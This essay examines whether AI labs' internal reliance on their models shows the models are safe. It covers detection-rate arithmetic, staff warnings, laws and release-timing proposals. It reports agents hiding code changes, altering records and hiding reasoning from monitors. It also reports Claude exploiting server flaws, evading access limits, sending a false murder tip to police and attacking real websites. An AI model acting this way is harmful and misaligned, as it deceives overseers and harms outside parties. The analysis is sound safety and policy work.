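The faults in Claude Code wasted customers' time and money. A lab also has to judge whether a model is safe, meaning here that it won't damage computer systems, deceive the people it works for or help somebody do serious harm. If researchers have trusted a model with their own code and experiments every day for six months and nothing terrible has happened, that can look like strong evidence of safety.

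The argument that a lab's reliance on its own model is evidence of the model's safety has five premises. Staff must do the kind of work that triggers dangerous failures, notice those failures, and report them to somebody who will act. The model must behave the same way with staff as with everyone else. The lab and people outside it must also be able to withstand any failure that happens during the trial.

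### Why reliance counts for something

A lab that relies on its own models has good reason to check what they do. If an agent corrupts the data for a training run, the lab can lose weeks of work and a great deal of computing. The people checking are experts who use the models heavily.

A clean record can look impressive after heavy use. Suppose a lab's 30,000 agents each finish ten tasks a day for 30 days, and nobody sees a dangerous failure in any of the 9 million tasks. By the rule of three, the lab could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 1 in 3 million.

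The difference between staff and customers matters much less when a lab uses a model only internally. Google's employees were a poor sample of Gmail's users, but an unreleased model's only users are the lab's own researchers, so a trial on their everyday work matches its real use about as closely as any trial could.

Real work also has an advantage over staged tests, because a request such as fixing an employee's script gives a model few signs that it is being tested. In a passage that Willison (2025) quoted, Anthropic wrote that Claude Haiku 4.5 had so clearly recognized three staged scenarios as tests that the results could not be trusted to represent its behaviour in real situations.

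At most, the argument supports continuing to use a model for the work it already does. It doesn't support releasing the model to people who will ask for other things, and it only weakly supports giving the model new kinds of internal work, as labs have been doing quickly. For example, staff who had spent the spring of 2026 checking Claude's bug fixes had learned little about how it would run an experiment overnight.

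### Mistakes that staff don't notice

An agent can do harm without interrupting anyone's work. Suppose a researcher asks it which of two training methods, A or B, produces the better model. Some of the test results for A fail to load, and the agent leaves them out of the average without saying so. If the missing questions were the hard ones, A will look better than it is. The researcher chooses A, and the next model turns out slightly worse than it would have been with B. Nobody reports the problem, because they never see the model that B would have produced.

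That agent was only careless, but an agent could also hide something. Case studies on Anthropic's alignment research blog include agents that altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. These cases give developers concrete failures to test for, but they don't show how often such failures happen in daily work. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, reports a similar worry among staff at the labs. Researchers said the most advanced unreleased models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading version of it.

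Silent defects like these greatly weaken the bound of 1 in 3 million. Let n be the number of tasks and d the chance that staff notice a dangerous failure when one happens. If they notice none, the highest plausible failure rate is

3 / (n × d)

With 9 million tasks and a d of 1 in 100, this comes to 1 in 30,000, which would mean 300 dangerous failures during the trial. A longer trial lowers the possible rate but not the number of failures that staff could have missed, which is 3/d, or 300, whether the trial covers 9 million tasks or 90 million.

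A lab can estimate d, the share of faults that reviewers catch, by planting known faults in agents' work. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted faults, d is about 0.3 for faults of that kind. This estimate is probably too high for real faults, which may be subtler than the ones engineers think of, particularly if an agent is hiding what it did.

Experts can also check every step of randomly chosen tasks. If they check 3,000 tasks and find nothing dangerous, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous failures is 1 in 1,000. If people notice only 1 in 100 dangerous failures in ordinary use, it would take 300,000 tasks with no dangerous failure noticed to give the same bound. At a lab whose agents finish 300,000 tasks a day, that bound would still allow 300 dangerous failures a day. The lab would do better to concentrate its checks on the tasks that could do the most damage, such as changes to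 its security systems.

Both methods assume that an expert who looks closely enough can recognize the failure. This may not be true for the most worrying kind, an AI system that tries to undermine human control. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring that danger. Companies publish results on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend, but Cotra points out that outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

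### Warnings from the people who rely on the models

Some of the staff who know the strongest models best still worry about their safety. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the most powerful internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

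These sources were anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so the article doesn't show what most staff think. But it does show that daily use has not reassured all of them.

It also casts doubt on whether managers would act on a warning. Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that executives would put profit first. The companies disagree. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed part of one model's training to improve security. Both steps suggest that managers sometimes act on warnings. But a lab gives up a large advantage when it stops using its best model, so its managers have a stronger reason to explain away a warning than Microsoft's managers had with a Windows update.

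Independent experts working inside a lab could help by comparing what staff report with what managers do about it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with such embedded evaluators, who have access like an employee's. They would be much less useful if the company could decide which of their findings to publish.

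### What Claude did on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of cases in which Claude did things on real websites that nobody had intended. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms when it should not have, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified had "minimal real-world impact".

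In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police form for tips about a murder without giving a name or contact details. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area" (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). Stan also cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them.

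The tip and the visa forms came from tests, not from employees using Claude for their work. Someone waiting for a result at work may look at how Claude got it, while a program can score the final answer in an evaluation without anyone reading the steps. Anthropic's report covers both evaluations and internal use, so its four categories are not necessarily a list of what staff encountered in their jobs.

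Anthropic took at least 68 days to find the false tip and report it to the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Claude sent the tip in July and the company told the police on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The delay probably did no harm because the tip ended up as spam, but a detective who took it seriously could have spent those weeks looking for a nonexistent witness.

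Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than four security incidents it had disclosed on 30 July and 9 September. Those incidents happened during hacking exercises in which Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

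The false instructions don't fully excuse the behaviour. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked, although it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Anthropic also noted that the models never tried to hide what they had done and sometimes tried to stop.

Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about one in 120 million, but that average is a poor guide because all four came from evaluations that a single outside partner had built. The lab could have run hundreds of millions of other tasks without an incident, then had several in a week of that partner's exercises. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible, and if it is true, months of ordinary use would probably not have exposed the problem.

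PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout* reports that even Anthropic's earlier scan of transcripts, which was designed to find such incidents, found only three of the four. The fourth happened in January, and Anthropic disclosed it in September.

Anthropic has since tried to shorten such delays. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The program blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, Anthropic also turned off live internet access for its internal tests. Tests without the internet are safer but reveal less about what Claude will do on real websites, so more of the evidence about that will have to come from real use.

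### When a failure during the trial is too expensive

Dogfooding works for an email program because the company can tolerate losing some mail. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, argues that labs can't assume the failures of an AI model will be as tolerable. Testing before release suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them, but an AI model can do harm while its developer is still the only user. For example, an agent that can change a lab's training code could weaken the safeguards on the next model before any customer had used either model.

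The danger can also come from the people with access. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used models, including Mythos Preview, for things outside their assigned work. Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, was exposed this way for about two weeks without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed off the route the same day, but it found out through an outside tip.

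In the same document, Anthropic admitted that an earlier risk report had not considered the company's platforms for human feedback as a source of danger. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". So a lab can misjudge the risk of its internal use even when it is trying to assess that risk.

Labs can reduce the damage from a failure by limiting a model's use and watching it closely, as OpenAI did with the model it had trained to work alone for long periods. Such restrictions are sensible, but they make the trial less like the work the model will do later. If a model behaves well for a month without access to the training systems, the lab still hasn't learned what it would do with access.

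### What the law requires

California already regulates labs' internal use of their models through the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The public has no right to see these summaries under the state's public records law.

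The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A lab could therefore comply without reporting thousands of small failures that reveal a dangerous tendency.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These include a loss of control that injures somebody. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The false murder tip almost certainly would not have qualified, because it injured nobody and was not an attempt to deceive Anthropic. Because the 15 days start at discovery, a lab that takes two months to notice a qualifying incident can still meet the deadline.

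The Act may do more to get warnings heard. Large developers must give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to raise concerns about them, and must send those staff monthly updates on the company's response. Google's leaders knew about the objections to Bard and launched it anyway, so a duty to answer employees would not have stopped them. But it would make it harder for a lab to leave a report unread in a database.

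New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports but is not due to take effect until January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies put on the market. Developers of the most powerful models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Recital 97, an explanatory passage in the Act, excludes a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that a lab uses for research and never sells may therefore escape these duties. Lawyers could dispute whether a model that wrote most of a product's code is essential to that product.

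After the October incidents, US officials said AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models, according to Stan. This demand goes further than SB 53 because it would require notifying a police department that received a false tip. But Stan cites no statute that requires this, and a company can't notify anyone of an incident it hasn't found.

### Whether the public should use a model first

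In late 2026 several people proposed stricter limits on one kind of internal use, in which a lab uses a new model to help build its successor. Amodei wants a law that would make labs wait before doing this. He suggested 60 to 90 days at first, and possibly much longer later. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, during which it will not use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, adds that the company is delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

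Some critics think the wait is far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would lead to the capabilities he fears, in which case the 14-day waits would add up to only 84 days. The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the plan a step in the right direction, but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

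Waiting also produces evidence about a model only if people use or test it in the meantime. During Anthropic's 14 days, staff can give the new model other work and run planned tests, but they can't give it the research that the wait is meant to make safer. At the end, they will know more about the model in general but almost nothing about how it behaves when it helps build another model.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would bar labs from using a model to build its successor until the public had used the model for at least 90 days. He thinks this would help labs correct faults in their models' behaviour, alert the public and governments to what the models can do, and keep power from concentrating in the leading company. He also expects labs to fall further behind in releasing their best models, because a release takes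 a lot of work that doesn't speed up research.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton proposes the simpler rule that labs may use only released models for internal research. His main concerns are secrecy and the race between companies. He estimates, using a chart from METR's study of Anthropic, that the company's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. He admits that his rule would not slow progress enough by itself.

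| Proposal | When a lab may use a new model to build its successor | What people could learn about the model first |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | After 60 to 90 days, perhaps longer later | How it does in planned tests and other internal work |
| Anthropic's voluntary rule | After 14 days | The same, with less time to find rare failures |
| Patel | After at least 90 days of public use | How it behaves with a large and varied public |
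| Brinton | Once the public has it | Very little, if the lab starts on the day of release |

The public's main advantage as a tester is its size. If a failure happens once in 100 million tasks, a lab whose agents finish 300,000 tasks a day has about a 4 per cent chance of encountering it in 14 days and 24 per cent in 90. If the public gave the model 100 million tasks a day, the failure would happen about 90 times in 90 days. Customers would also use the model in languages, trades and moods that are rare at the lab.

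The larger volume of public use helps much less if the failure happens only in AI research. If 1 in 10,000 of the public's tasks were AI research, the public would give the model 900,000 such tasks in 90 days, whereas the lab's agents could do 27 million. Internal use is therefore a much better test for this kind of failure.

The public's share may be even smaller, because labs restrict this use. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had secretly limited how well one of its public models could help with AI research, and reversed the policy after developers accused it of sabotage. Fortune (2026) reports that the company would still downgrade some requests, partly to stop customers from building competing systems and partly for national security. Anthropic said this did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning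 work, but the requests it does affect are likely to be among those most like Anthropic's own research.

Patel accepts that public models might have to refuse to do advanced AI research so that foreign rivals can't use them for it. Such refusals would make his proposal less useful for finding defects, because 90 days of public use would include no examples of the model doing that research. The lab would then start its research with a version that does not refuse, which the public has never used.

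Public use can still reveal general habits. A model that hides a failed test from a bank's programmers may well hide one from the lab's researchers. But even a long public release may not reveal every such habit. Haiku 4.5 had been public for about nine months, three times as long as Patel would require, when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

The strongest objection to releasing models first is misuse. A stranger might bypass a model's safeguards and get help with a biological weapon, and the lab couldn't take that help back. Mills reports that people at the labs and elsewhere are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would in effect make the lab's employees the only testers.

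Patel answers that a model too dangerous for the public is too dangerous to build its successor. He argues that if a lab's monitors can't catch a user who wants a weapon, they can't catch a group of agents planting flaws in the next model. This is persuasive when the worry is that the model itself will deceive people, as some of Mills's sources described, but less so when the danger comes from the user. A model that explains too much about viruses could be disastrous if a few strangers used it, yet fairly safe among vetted researchers designing computer chips. The contractors who misused Anthropic's models show that a lab can't assume its insiders are trustworthy, but it can check a few thousand people much more thoroughly than a billion.

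Anthropic's spokesperson conceded part of Patel's argument, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Releasing a model doesn't make it safe either. A more cautious lab could first release a model with safeguards against misuse and learn from public use for 90 days. It could then let a small group of staff use the model for AI research with limited permissions, while outside evaluators checked a random sample of its work in full. This would delay progress by months, and few labs would accept the delay unless their competitors had to do the same.
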